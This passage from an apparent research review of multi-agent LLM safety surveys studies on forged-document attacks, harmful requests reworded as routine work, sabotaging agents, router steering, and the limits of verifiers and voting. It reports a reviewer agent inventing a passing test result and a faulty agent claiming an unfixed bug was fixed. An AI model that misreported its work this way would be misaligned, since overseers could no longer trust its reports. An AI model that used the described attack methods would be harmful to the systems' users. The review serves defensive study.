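Other studies have found that rules and restrictions can be lost without any attacker. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that summaries kept facts but dropped the limits on how other agents could use them. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), an orchestrator handled financial cases and saw only its subagents' written reports. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss of policy facts rose from 0% for a single agent to 85% for the orchestrator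 and its subagents.

It is less clear whether the loss requires a weak model. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs containing twelve facts through six successive handovers. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%. In that test, the loss depended almost entirely on the model's capability. But Zeng had told the models to pass on everything, whereas a reader summarising a few thousand pages of contracts must decide what to leave out.

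Strong models can lose a good deal of information when they have to work something out and then write it down for another agent. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared two setups on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, passing on a note of at most 300 characters, long enough to state all the rules. All six models tested learned less in the chain, even though every agent in a chain ran on the same model.

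Most of that loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could see the full record of earlier rounds, a note of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Wang and Mannby's systems had only one reader between the files and the orchestrator, so their near-perfect results with a strong reader may not carry over to longer chains.

The reader's ability also matters a lot in ordinary work. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small models read documents and summarise them for large ones. On questions about patient records, enlarging the summarising model from about one to seven billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion raised it by only 12%. These are old models and nobody was attacking them. Still,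 this study and Wang and Mannby's suggest that a builder who can afford one better model should often use it as the reader.

He and colleagues sorted the summarising models' errors into three groups of similar size: wrong answers, no answer at all, and missing details. A strong model can easily notice that a report contains no answer, but it is much less likely to notice a missing detail, such as the fact that a forged amendment has no registration number.

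Information can also be lost on the way from the orchestrator to the worker. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator passed programming tasks to a worker that received only what the orchestrator wrote. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a required detail, such as the exact name of a data field, but never passed it on. This was most common in the compliance-review tasks, where builds with such an omission averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44. A strong orchestrator can therefore make a weaker worker fail by leaving required details out of its brief.

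### Giving the final model the source

If the harm comes from lost evidence, giving the final model the original record should prevent it. Wang and Mannby tested this in their simulated chain, where five aggregators without that record had passed on 751 of their workers' 757 errors. The aggregators' strength had made little difference, since Opus 5 was wrong on 95.3% of questions and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash on 96.0%. When the same aggregators received the original record along with the report, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the attack fooled the workers just as often.

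The aggregators that made the 751 errors had a confident report, no source and no sign that anything was wrong, so it would be harsh to blame their judgement. Similarly, when Zeng planted a wrong name in a message, the name was still there after three more handovers in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. No model could have corrected it from the message alone.

A further experiment, with 13 models and no chain, supports the same explanation. Each model first answered from the original passage and then received a message from a supposed expert who gave a citation for the wrong answer. When Wang and Mannby had removed the passage, the models switched to the wrong answer in 1,161 of 2,340 trials. When the passage remained visible, they switched in 90, all by GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 112 errors in 180 trials without the passage and none with it.

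So access to the source can protect a weak model as well as a strong one, but only if the model can recognise which document to trust. The source in these two experiments was unusually helpful, because it was a short, genuine passage that contained the answer. In the file store, the orchestrator could read both a genuine record and a forged one, and had to decide which to believe. Even with that access, GPT-5.6-sol accepted the forged correction on 172 of 180 questions.

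*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) also found that access to the original material wasn't enough. Groups of agents drew a false conclusion from a shared feed of information, and more than half still accepted it after a judge with that access had reviewed it. Each piece of evidence was true, and the error lay in an unverified connection between them, so there was no forged document for the judge to find.

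Even when a report is protected from tampering, the model that receives it still needs access to the source. Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator turn a user's request into a list of requirements, which ordinary software then signed so that any later change would be detectable. The signature stopped attackers from changing the list on its way to the other agents. But a single malicious line added before the signing raised the share of unsafe decisions from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. All the unsafe decisions under this attack followed from a list that was already wrong before it was signed. Likewise, if Haiku believed a forged contract, signing its report wouldn't correct the mistake before Opus read it.

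Supplying the source also removes part of the reason for delegating. If the strong model in the contracts assistant had to read all three hundred contracts, the cheap reader would save nothing. More practically, the reader could name the file and quote the clause behind each finding, and the strong model could open only the files that matter to the answer. Tools for this are still immature. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that many systems record their sources or tool calls but rarely connect them to particular claims or track them from one agent to another.

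### Whether suspicion is enough

Wang and Mannby tried lighter defences in a small trial with a real coding agent. The undefended system gave the attacker's answer on 15 of 40 questions. A verifier that made the reader quote the original record reduced this to 3, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. An orchestrator instructed to read the record directly made no errors. Forty questions per group are too few to show which of the three defences works best.

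Warning the verifier to be sceptical worked even though it had no instruction to obtain the original record. This counts slightly against the idea that access to the source is all that matters. Perhaps the warning made the system look again at evidence it already had.

In the simulated setting, a verifier that quoted the source brought errors to zero for all three models tested. A verifier that only asserted the right answer protected two of them but did worse with gpt-4o-mini.

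Suspicion may also lead a system to reject true records, and Wang and Mannby don't report how often that happened. *Hearsay* (2026), which tested whether models could audit the records that coding agents leave of their work, gives some reason for concern. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, one model caught all 14 fabricated sentences and another caught 11. But the first also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and the second 11 of 14. When asked only what had happened, the first model repeated the fabricated sentence every time as the agent's own account. A sceptical instruction can therefore make a big difference, but a model that distrusts most honest records isn't much use as a check.

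### Which model is the weak one?

Wang and Mannby compared 18 models and found that those more resistant to forged documents tended to be less resistant to bare assertions (a rank correlation of −0.76). This makes it even harder to say which agent is "weakest". The first section gave the results for six of the models, and the results for the other twelve follow.

| Model | Swayed by a forged document | Swayed by a bare assertion |
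|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 24% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53% | 2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25% | 58% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 43% |

Haiku is much safer than Opus 5 by the forged-document score, at 26% against 91%. In the file store, Opus was safer, and under the combined attack it failed on one question while Haiku failed on 136. The order probably reversed because the simulated test gave a careful model no other records to compare with the forgery. The same reversal occurred with gpt-4o-mini, which had one of the lowest forged-document scores. When it read for Opus 4.6, it led the system to the attacker's answer on 98 of 180 questions, compared with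 four when Opus read for itself.

A builder who chose a reader by how well it resisted a single forged document would therefore have picked Haiku over Opus 5, and gpt-4o-mini over Opus 4.6. Both choices would have made the file-reading system less safe. The test in which the model searched the files itself did predict the better reader.

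## When a strong model makes up for a weak one

Wang and Mannby's aggregators corrected every error once they had the original record, so a model placed after a less safe one can cancel its failures. To do that, it has to meet three conditions:

1. It sees the harmful content, or the evidence that something is wrong.
2. It recognises the problem.
3. It can stop or correct the work, and does so before the harm is done.

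Suppose the evidence of a weak model's failure reaches the strong model in a share s of cases. The strong model recognises a share d of the failures that reach it, and stops or corrects a share c of those it recognises. The share of failures that get through, which is the p in the earlier formula for a reader followed by an aggregator, is then:

p = 1 − s × d × c

If all three shares are 90%, 27% of the failures get through, so a reader that fails on 30% of attempts still causes harm on about 8%. If any share is zero, every failure gets through. A more capable model mainly raises d, while s and c depend mostly on the system's layout and permissions.

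Even a single agent can fail at each of these points. Ding and colleagues examined the desktop tasks on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet, or both Sonnet and the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus, caused harm in every run. When a software project contained malicious code, both models trusted its documentation and ran the setup scripts without opening them. On another task, Opus recognized that a site was for gambling but still wrote the trading guide the user wanted. Opus was better than Sonnet at recognizing disguised threats, such as fake system pop-ups, but its greater capability didn't help with files that neither model opened.

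Catching a problem late may not help. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested orchestrators that received unsafe advice from subagents. When a dangerous action was completed, the harmful change stayed in place 96.1% of the time.

### A planner that refuses

When the danger lies in the user's request, a planner is well placed to meet all three conditions, because it reads the whole request first and the executor may receive only what the planner writes. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives, using 30 harmful requests written in two versions, one openly harmful and one reworded as routine office work. For example, a request to reveal a payment key became a request to check the payment credentials.

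Each of four executor models received every request by five routes, three times per route. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner for Haiku. On two of the routes, the executor's instructions said that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. The table gives compliance rates.

| Route to the executor | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
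|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request, no planner | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded request, no planner | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Reworded request, planner's output as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Open request, planner's output as an approved task | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reworded request, planner's output as an approved task | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

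The agents had no tools, so these figures measure willingness to help with harm, not harm done.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by subtracting the first row from the second, the planner's effect by subtracting the second row from the third, and the effect of the approval message by subtracting the third row from the fifth. They also ran all five routes on 84 harmful scenarios adapted from four published benchmarks.

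| Change in compliance, in points | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | +21 | +8 | +14 | +14 |
| Planner | −23 | 0 | +4 | −9 |
| Approval message | +2 | −17 | +11 | +16 |
| All three together | 0 | −9 | +30 | +21 |
| Rewording, benchmark scenarios | +11 | −3 | +13 | +23 |
| All three together, benchmark scenarios | +2 | −4 | +10 | −6 |

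On the original 30 scenarios, six of the twelve separate effects were significant individually, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Of the four combined effects, only Gemini's was significant after correction. Pooling the original and benchmark scenarios gave much stronger evidence for the effect of rewording. In the pooled data, rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and 24 for DeepSeek, all significant after correction, but had practically no effect for Claude. The evidence for the planner and approval effects is suggestive at best.

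With GPT as the executor, Haiku seems to partly compensate for GPT's weaker safety. On reworded requests the system complied 43.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Haiku and 64.4% for GPT when each received the request directly. With Gemini or DeepSeek as the executor, the system complied more often than either of its models did alone. But this didn't hold on the benchmark scenarios, where the planner and approval message together lowered compliance by 9 points for GPT, 3 for Gemini and 29 for DeepSeek, calculated by subtracting the rewording effect from the combined effect.

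Gemini's compliance rose from 8.9% when it received open requests directly to 38.9% in the pipeline. Rewording alone accounts for about half of the increase, and the planner and approval message account for the rest. Gemini was the strictest of the four models on direct open requests, so a builder who used that test to choose an executor would have picked the model whose compliance rose most in the pipeline.

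Liu and colleagues also ran same-model controls, with one model as both planner and executor.

| Executor | Combined effect, same model as planner | Combined effect, Haiku as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +17 points | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +66 points | +30 points |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +41 points | +21 points |

When Gemini planned for itself, it complied with 75.6% of the reworded requests, almost twice as many as when Haiku planned. In all three cases, the pipeline was safer with Haiku as the planner than with the executor's own model. This is the study's best evidence that a strong model can make up for a weak one, although Haiku didn't bring Gemini or DeepSeek back down to their rates for open requests with no planner. When Haiku was the executor, the combined effect was −14 points with Haiku as the planner and −9 with GPT. Liu and colleagues tested only some of the sixteen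 possible pairs, so they can't fully separate the planner's effect from the executor's.

They attribute the planner's protection mainly to refusal. On open requests, GPT complied in 6.3% of cases when Haiku refused and 78.6% when Haiku produced steps. A refusal left GPT with no task to carry out, which would explain the 6.3%. By contrast, in the OpenAI Agents system that Arora and colleagues tested, the worker could still do the task after the planner had apologised.

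Liu and colleagues compare the 78.6% with the 64.4% for reworded requests without a planner and conclude that a planner's steps can make the executor more compliant. I don't think the comparison supports this. The 78.6% fits 11 of 14 runs, which is a very small sample, and Haiku had presumably already refused the most obviously harmful requests. The two figures also come from different versions of the requests.

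Refusals also can't explain most of the 23-point fall in GPT's compliance with reworded requests. Haiku refused 46.7% of the open requests but only 8.9% of the reworded ones. Even if GPT would have complied with every request that Haiku refused, those refusals would account for at most nine points. When GPT planned for itself, it refused just 1.1% of the reworded requests as a planner, yet compliance still fell by 24 points. Something else in the planners' output, perhaps added warnings or vaguer wording, must have had a larger effect.

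The executor's instructions had a larger effect than the planner. When Liu and colleagues replaced the approval message with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, GPT's compliance with reworded requests fell from 60.0% to 13.3% and DeepSeek's from 60.0% to 23.3%. The weaker model could often recognise the harm itself, but its original instructions presented the question as settled. This change is free for a builder to make, but Liu and colleagues report no test of the new instruction on harmless tasks, so it may also make the executor refuse legitimate work.

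All these rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini judged the main experiment, including its own answers as an executor. In a sample of those answers, it rated 47.7% as compliant, while Claude Haiku rated 19.5% and Gemini 25.5%. The rewording effect for GPT-4o-mini was 27 points when it judged itself, 23 with Gemini as judge and −3 with Haiku. DeepSeek's effect was more stable, at 13 to 16 points under all three judges. The GPT-4o-mini comparison used only one run per scenario, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

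### A stage that repairs

Besides letting an agent refuse work, a system can let a later agent change what an earlier one produced. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) built a coding pipeline in which a product manager, an architect and a project manager prepared the work, an engineer wrote the code and a quality-assurance agent reviewed it. The pipeline worked on 164 short Python problems. In half the runs, the engineer had instructions to insert subtle bugs and misleading comments.

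In the basic version, the reviewer wrote a report, but no agent acted on it. In the repair version, if the reviewer found something wrong, it passed its report to a "fixer", which could rewrite the code. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model in every role | Honest engineer, no repair | Sabotaging engineer, no repair | Honest engineer, with repair | Sabotaging engineer, with repair |
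|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 83.5% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 83.5% | 81.1% |

Sabotage lowered the Qwen 27B pipeline's score by 53.7 points without repair and by 0.6 with it. With the original, longer role prompts, the drop was 39.0 points without repair and zero with it. Larger models generally did more damage as saboteurs, probably because they were better at following the instruction to insert bugs that didn't stop the code from running. They were also good at finding and fixing those bugs.

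Every role in a given run used the same model, so this result shows how much a review helps when the reviewing agent can change the outcome, rather than how a strong model makes up for a weak one. The basic pipeline also had a reviewer, but that reviewer couldn't affect the code. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had a similar power to change the outcome.

The conditions also favoured the fixer, which had the problem statement, the complete code and honest plans from the earlier agents. The problems were short enough for Qwen 27B to solve almost all of them itself. McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs in large code repositories to be harder to repair. A corrupted design from the earlier agents might also mislead the fixer as well as the engineer.

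With models of at least nine billion parameters, sabotage still succeeded on 19 problems. In seven, the reviewer approved the buggy code. One reviewer invented a passing result for a test that the code failed. In another 11, the reviewer reported a problem but the fixer's code still failed. In the last one, Qwen 27B's reviewer diagnosed the bug correctly, but its report happened to contain the phrase that the software used to detect approval, so the software skipped the fixer and returned the buggy code.

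The results change how we should read an earlier finding that pipelines of this shape are brittle. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and tested them on code, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 23.7 points on average in linear systems, where work passes one way down a chain. It fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent sees several agents' answers.

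McAllister and colleagues suggest that the linear systems did badly because they had no corrective stage. Huang and colleagues had already found evidence for this. In one linear coding system, a faulty coder lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling the agents to challenge one another's work raised it to 70.7, and adding an "inspector" that could correct messages raised it to 74.4. Doing both raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. So a linear system can tolerate a faulty agent, but it needs another agent near the end that can reject or repair what it receives.

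Such an agent also needs to judge the work itself and ignore claims about it. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent spotted a bug, and the faulty agent left it in place but added a comment saying it was fixed. The first agent then approved the code. More obvious errors were sometimes less harmful. In three of the six systems, increasing the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the final result, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong and asked for corrections.

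### Strong orchestrators over weaker workers

Ding and colleagues' desktop experiment is closer to the arrangement the compensation claim describes. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model that operates a computer screen, refused none of their tasks. They tested it alone and as the worker under two much stronger orchestrators. The UI-TARS rates below combine results for 12 kinds of harm, and a task counts as harmful if harm occurred in any of three runs.

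| Orchestrator | Worker | Tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 92.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 83.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.7% |
| None | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% |

With GPT-5 in charge, the system caused harm on eight fewer tasks out of 300, which is almost no change. Sonnet reduced the number by 35, including 16 tasks in which the agent could install malware. This compensates somewhat for the weak model, but the system still caused harm on five tasks out of six.

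The comparison may understate what the orchestrators contributed, because no system used UI-TARS in both roles and the layout itself had made Sonnet less safe. But with Sonnet as the orchestrator, the system did less harm when the worker was UI-TARS, which never refuses, than when it was a second Sonnet. The small model probably failed to complete some of the harmful actions, so its lack of skill would explain part of the apparent protection.

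Ding and colleagues' logs may explain why a strong orchestrator helped so little. In the system they analysed, where GPT-5 was the orchestrator and Sonnet the worker, nearly all refusals came from GPT-5 before it delegated any work. Much of the harm in these tasks becomes apparent only during the work, so GPT-5 was judging each task when it had the least evidence.

The size of the subtasks also mattered. Of 80 tasks, GPT-5 refused five when it handed out the work two steps at a time and 15 when it handed over each task whole. This is surprising, since handing over work in smaller pieces gives an orchestrator more chances to stop. Ding and colleagues think that writing out the full plan makes the danger visible.

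A safe worker can't easily make up for an unsafe orchestrator either. Ding and colleagues retested Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone but carried out as GPT-5's worker. It caused harm on 27.9% of them when given the user's original instruction again, and on 79.1% when given the full list of GPT-5's subtasks instead. Even when it could see every step, Sonnet seldom recognised the danger without the user's own description of the task.

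Seeing more can also make an orchestrator less safe, because a worker's message may contain the attack. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which a malicious worker reported a failure and used the report to steer the orchestrator's new plan. With no added defence, Magentic-One blocked 35.0% of these attacks when it ran on the stronger GPT-5.6-sol and 47.8% when it ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. The stronger model seems to have been easier to steer.

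Mallick and colleagues' own system, Kaer, keeps the workers' reports from the planner, which needs notice of a failure but not the worker's own description of it. A worker that fails must choose a reason from a fixed list, the planner can make only certain kinds of repair, and software checks the new plan against the user's permissions. Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks with GPT-5.6-sol and 88.0% with GPT-5.6-terra. Most of the attacks that succeeded used unchecked false results. In a further test, adding a language model to check each worker's output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both models.

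### Does the checker have to be stronger?

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervisor can prevent honest mistakes by small agents. The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and recording damaged stock. A supervisor followed a recording of an agent's run and, before each irreversible action, could let the action go ahead or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. Canale and Soulis then restored the shop to its state just before the replaced action and let the small agent continue from there, five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. They measured the supervisor's effect as the difference in success rate between the two sets of runs.

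| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened (of 62) | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

All five supervisors helped, but even the best raised success by less than half. They intervened in nearly every failing run and seldom in a successful one, so they could usually tell that something was wrong. They had more trouble choosing an action that fixed it.

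Only Gemini scored higher as a supervisor than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the difference between them could be chance, even though DeepSeek is a small open model and was one of the workers whose mistakes the supervisors had to catch. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, although it was among the best at diagnosing the same runs afterward. When it could study a whole run and knew the run had failed, its fixes raised success by 45.2 points. Working live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, which left the important decision to the agent. Gemini and DeepSeek produced at least five times as much reasoning per decision, so the amount of reasoning may have mattered more than the strength of the model.

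Checking one action against a rule can be much easier than doing the whole task. *PolicyGuard* (2026) added a verifier to a customer-service agent and measured how often the agent completed a task correctly in all four attempts. With a GPT-5.4 agent, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with a checklist produced about half the gain of a full-size verifier. When GPT-5.4-mini was both agent and verifier, the score on cases involving policy violations rose by 29.2 points. The weaker agent broke the rules more often, so the verifier had more violations to catch.

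Even a strong verifier helps much less if it doesn't look at the evidence. *TeamBench* (2026) found that verifiers often approved work that should have failed. The false-acceptance rate was 49.4% where they gave a verdict, and 22.3% on a more conservative count that included missing verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 often approved work without inspecting it, while Gemini 3 Flash tended to repeat the executor's claim that it had finished. Verifiers that edited the work could also make it worse, and their edits lowered scores by about ten points on the tasks that a single agent already did best.

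A stronger checker helps when checking requires knowledge that the first model lacks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared verifiers of different strengths. On TriviaQA, which asks open factual questions, verifiers tended to detect errors better the more their capability exceeded the first model's (a correlation of 0.63). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the correlation was only 0.12, and verifiers of the same size from another model family did best. Neither benchmark tests safety, but a checker looking for a false fact in a contract faces a similar problem.

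A check may reduce dangerous actions by less than it reduces the adoption of unsafe advice. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, an independent check reduced the share of cases in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 34.9%. The orchestrator took the dangerous action in 42.6% of tasks when it had adopted the advice and in 12.2% when it hadn't. If the check doesn't change those two rates, dangerous actions fall only from about 32% of tasks to 23%. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, evidence against the risky advice turned up in 35.2% of tasks instead of 16.2%, but evidence in its favour also rose from 39.0% to 64.5%.

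## Voting, routing and discussion among unequal models

Models of unequal safety can also do the same job side by side, without supervising one another. In the contracts assistant, three models might each read a share of the contracts, all read every contract and vote, or discuss their answers and revise them. The averaging claim seems most natural here, because no model has authority over the others.

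### One model for each request

A router sends each request to one of several models. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Azure AI Foundry among the commercial services that use routers. If a router chooses at random with fixed probabilities, its failure rate is the weighted mean of its models' failure rates, as in the strict averaging claim, so it can't be safer than its safest model. A builder who adds a less safe model to such a router must be doing it for price or speed.

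The average applies to requests that people send once. Suppose the safer of two models fails on 1% of harmful requests, the other fails on those and on a further 29%, and the router sends one request in ten to the less safe model. A single attempt then succeeds 3.9% of the time, which is the weighted mean. Someone who can send the same request ten times has a 65% chance of reaching the less safe model at least once, which raises the success rate to 20%. With enough repeats, it approaches the less safe model's rate of 30%. A user who can choose that model from a menu has a 30% success rate on the first attempt.

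An attacker can also repeat an attempt without typing a request. If the router assigns each contract separately, a forged amendment in one file has a one in ten chance of being read by the less safe model, but copies in ten files give the forger ten chances. Long tasks have a similar effect, because an agent that routes each of 20 steps separately will use the less safe model at least once in 88% of its tasks.

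*RerouteGuard* (2026) found that attackers can steer harmful requests towards a router's less safe model, and concluded that "a system's security ultimately depends on its weakest model". That is about right for attackers who can steer the router or keep trying, but too pessimistic for an ordinary user who asks once, for whom the models' average safety is a better estimate.

A router that reads each request could in principle beat both the average and the safest model by sending the request to a model that handles it well. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this with 44 models and 393 harmful requests, using kinds of harm that weren't in the router's training data, and compared the router with the single model that had looked safest in training. With two models to choose from, the router reduced harmful answers from 23.0% to 22.3% on average, and with all 44 it reduced them from 11.3% to 8.2%. In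 most pools of models, the router sent every request to that single model.

Routing helps even less against planted files. In a set of agent tasks where the attack arrived in a tool's output, a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two points, because it had to choose the model before the attack appeared.

### Votes and shared mistakes

Voting limits the effect of an unsafe model more than routing does. With three voters, one bad model can't change the result if the other two agree on the right answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if a strict majority of models give the same answer, and keep giving it however the input varies within set limits, the result of the vote stays the same too. The protection a vote gives therefore depends on how often the models fail together.

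Suppose three models each fail on a share f of attempts, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. In the simplest model of this, all three share one outcome in a fraction ρ of cases and fail independently in the rest. The vote's failure rate is then:

F = ρf + (1 − ρ)(3f² − 2f³)

The second bracket is the majority-vote formula for equal failure rates. With f at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation between failures | Failure rate of the vote |
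|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% |
| 0.77 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

A single model that fails on 6% of attempts would be safer than the vote if the correlation were above 0.44, and it would need one call instead of three.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of two models, although each came from a different developer. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Because forecasting errors vary in size, the 0.77 is only a rough guide to how often models are wrong together on a yes-or-no question.

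Voting can also do worse than the best single model on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Replacing every voter with a more accurate model may therefore mean that the models make fewer mistakes but voting corrects a smaller share of them.

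Some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and reported scores from 0.021 to 0.465 for four pairs. A builder can't assume that two models' errors are independent, or that they are nearly identical, without testing those models.

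In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, after a radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm. They then formed four fixed groups of three models and took a majority vote in each. They defined a synchronised failure as all three members choosing the same wrong option.

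| Voting group | Vote wrong, no documents | Synchronised failure, no documents | Vote wrong, retrieved documents | Synchronised failure, retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 13.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 14.5% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 in three sizes | 20.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 | 20.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

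The synchronised failures in the last row are calculated from the averages over the four groups, which were 5.9% without documents and 6.5% with them. Both rates are high. Without documents, the 34 models were wrong on 26.5% of questions on average. Three independent models with that error rate would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often.

In the group of large models with retrieved documents, more than two thirds of the wrong votes were unanimous, so sending only split votes to a human would have missed them. On one question all 34 models were wrong, and 33 of them chose an option marked as high-risk, so no choice of voters could have produced the right answer.

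On average, the votes were less accurate than the best member of the group and made more high-risk errors, though they did better than the average of the 34 models. Wind and colleagues describe this as a regression towards the centre of the group. Shared mistakes produced this result, although it resembles averaging. The comparison is somewhat biased against voting, because the best member seems to have been identified on the same 200 questions, which a builder couldn't do in advance. In Bhatti and Vaddina's data, choosing the best single model in hindsight made it look 4 to 11 points safer than the model a builder would have picked.

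Better evidence reduced high-risk errors far more than voting did. Adding a short clinical note that supported the correct answer cut them from 12.0% to 2.6%. This is an upper limit on the benefit, because the clinicians who wrote the notes knew the answers. The result still agrees with the forged-record experiments, in which the original document protected models that had no defense without it.

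Voting is more likely to help when models make different mistakes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge whether content is safe, and recorded when they changed a verdict without good reason. These changed verdicts overlapped by less than a fifth between any two judges. The paper suggests that a vote could therefore be steadier than any one judge, but leaves testing this to later work.

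More votes can make the result worse. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAL2M* that several weaker but highly correlated models can outvote a strong one, and propose learning from past cases which model to trust on each kind of question. Watts and Sokol prove that repeated votes from identical checkers can make failures arbitrarily rare if the checkers approve some safe output more often than any unsafe one. If they approve an unsafe output most often, a strict enough vote will select it.

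### A malicious member

The less safe models discussed so far made mistakes unintentionally. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one member is deliberately malicious. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different field, and added a sixth that they had made malicious by instructing it to give harmful or wrong answers, altering its internal activations, fine-tuning it on bad answers, or rewarding it for bad ones.

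The researchers combined the models in four ways, with two versions of each. In the first, a router chose one model. In the second, the models exchanged answers or feedback in text. The third combined the models' scores for each possible next word to choose the word, and the fourth merged the models' weights into a single model. The researchers tested these methods on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction-following.

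The malicious model lowered scores by an average of 7.94% on safety and 7.12% on reasoning, but the drops varied greatly between methods. The table shows scores on CocoNot, which tests whether models decline requests they should decline, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The "worst" columns show scores with the kind of malicious model that lowered them the most.

| Method | CocoNot, no malicious model | CocoNot, worst | GSM8K, no malicious model | GSM8K, worst |
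|---|---|---|---|---|
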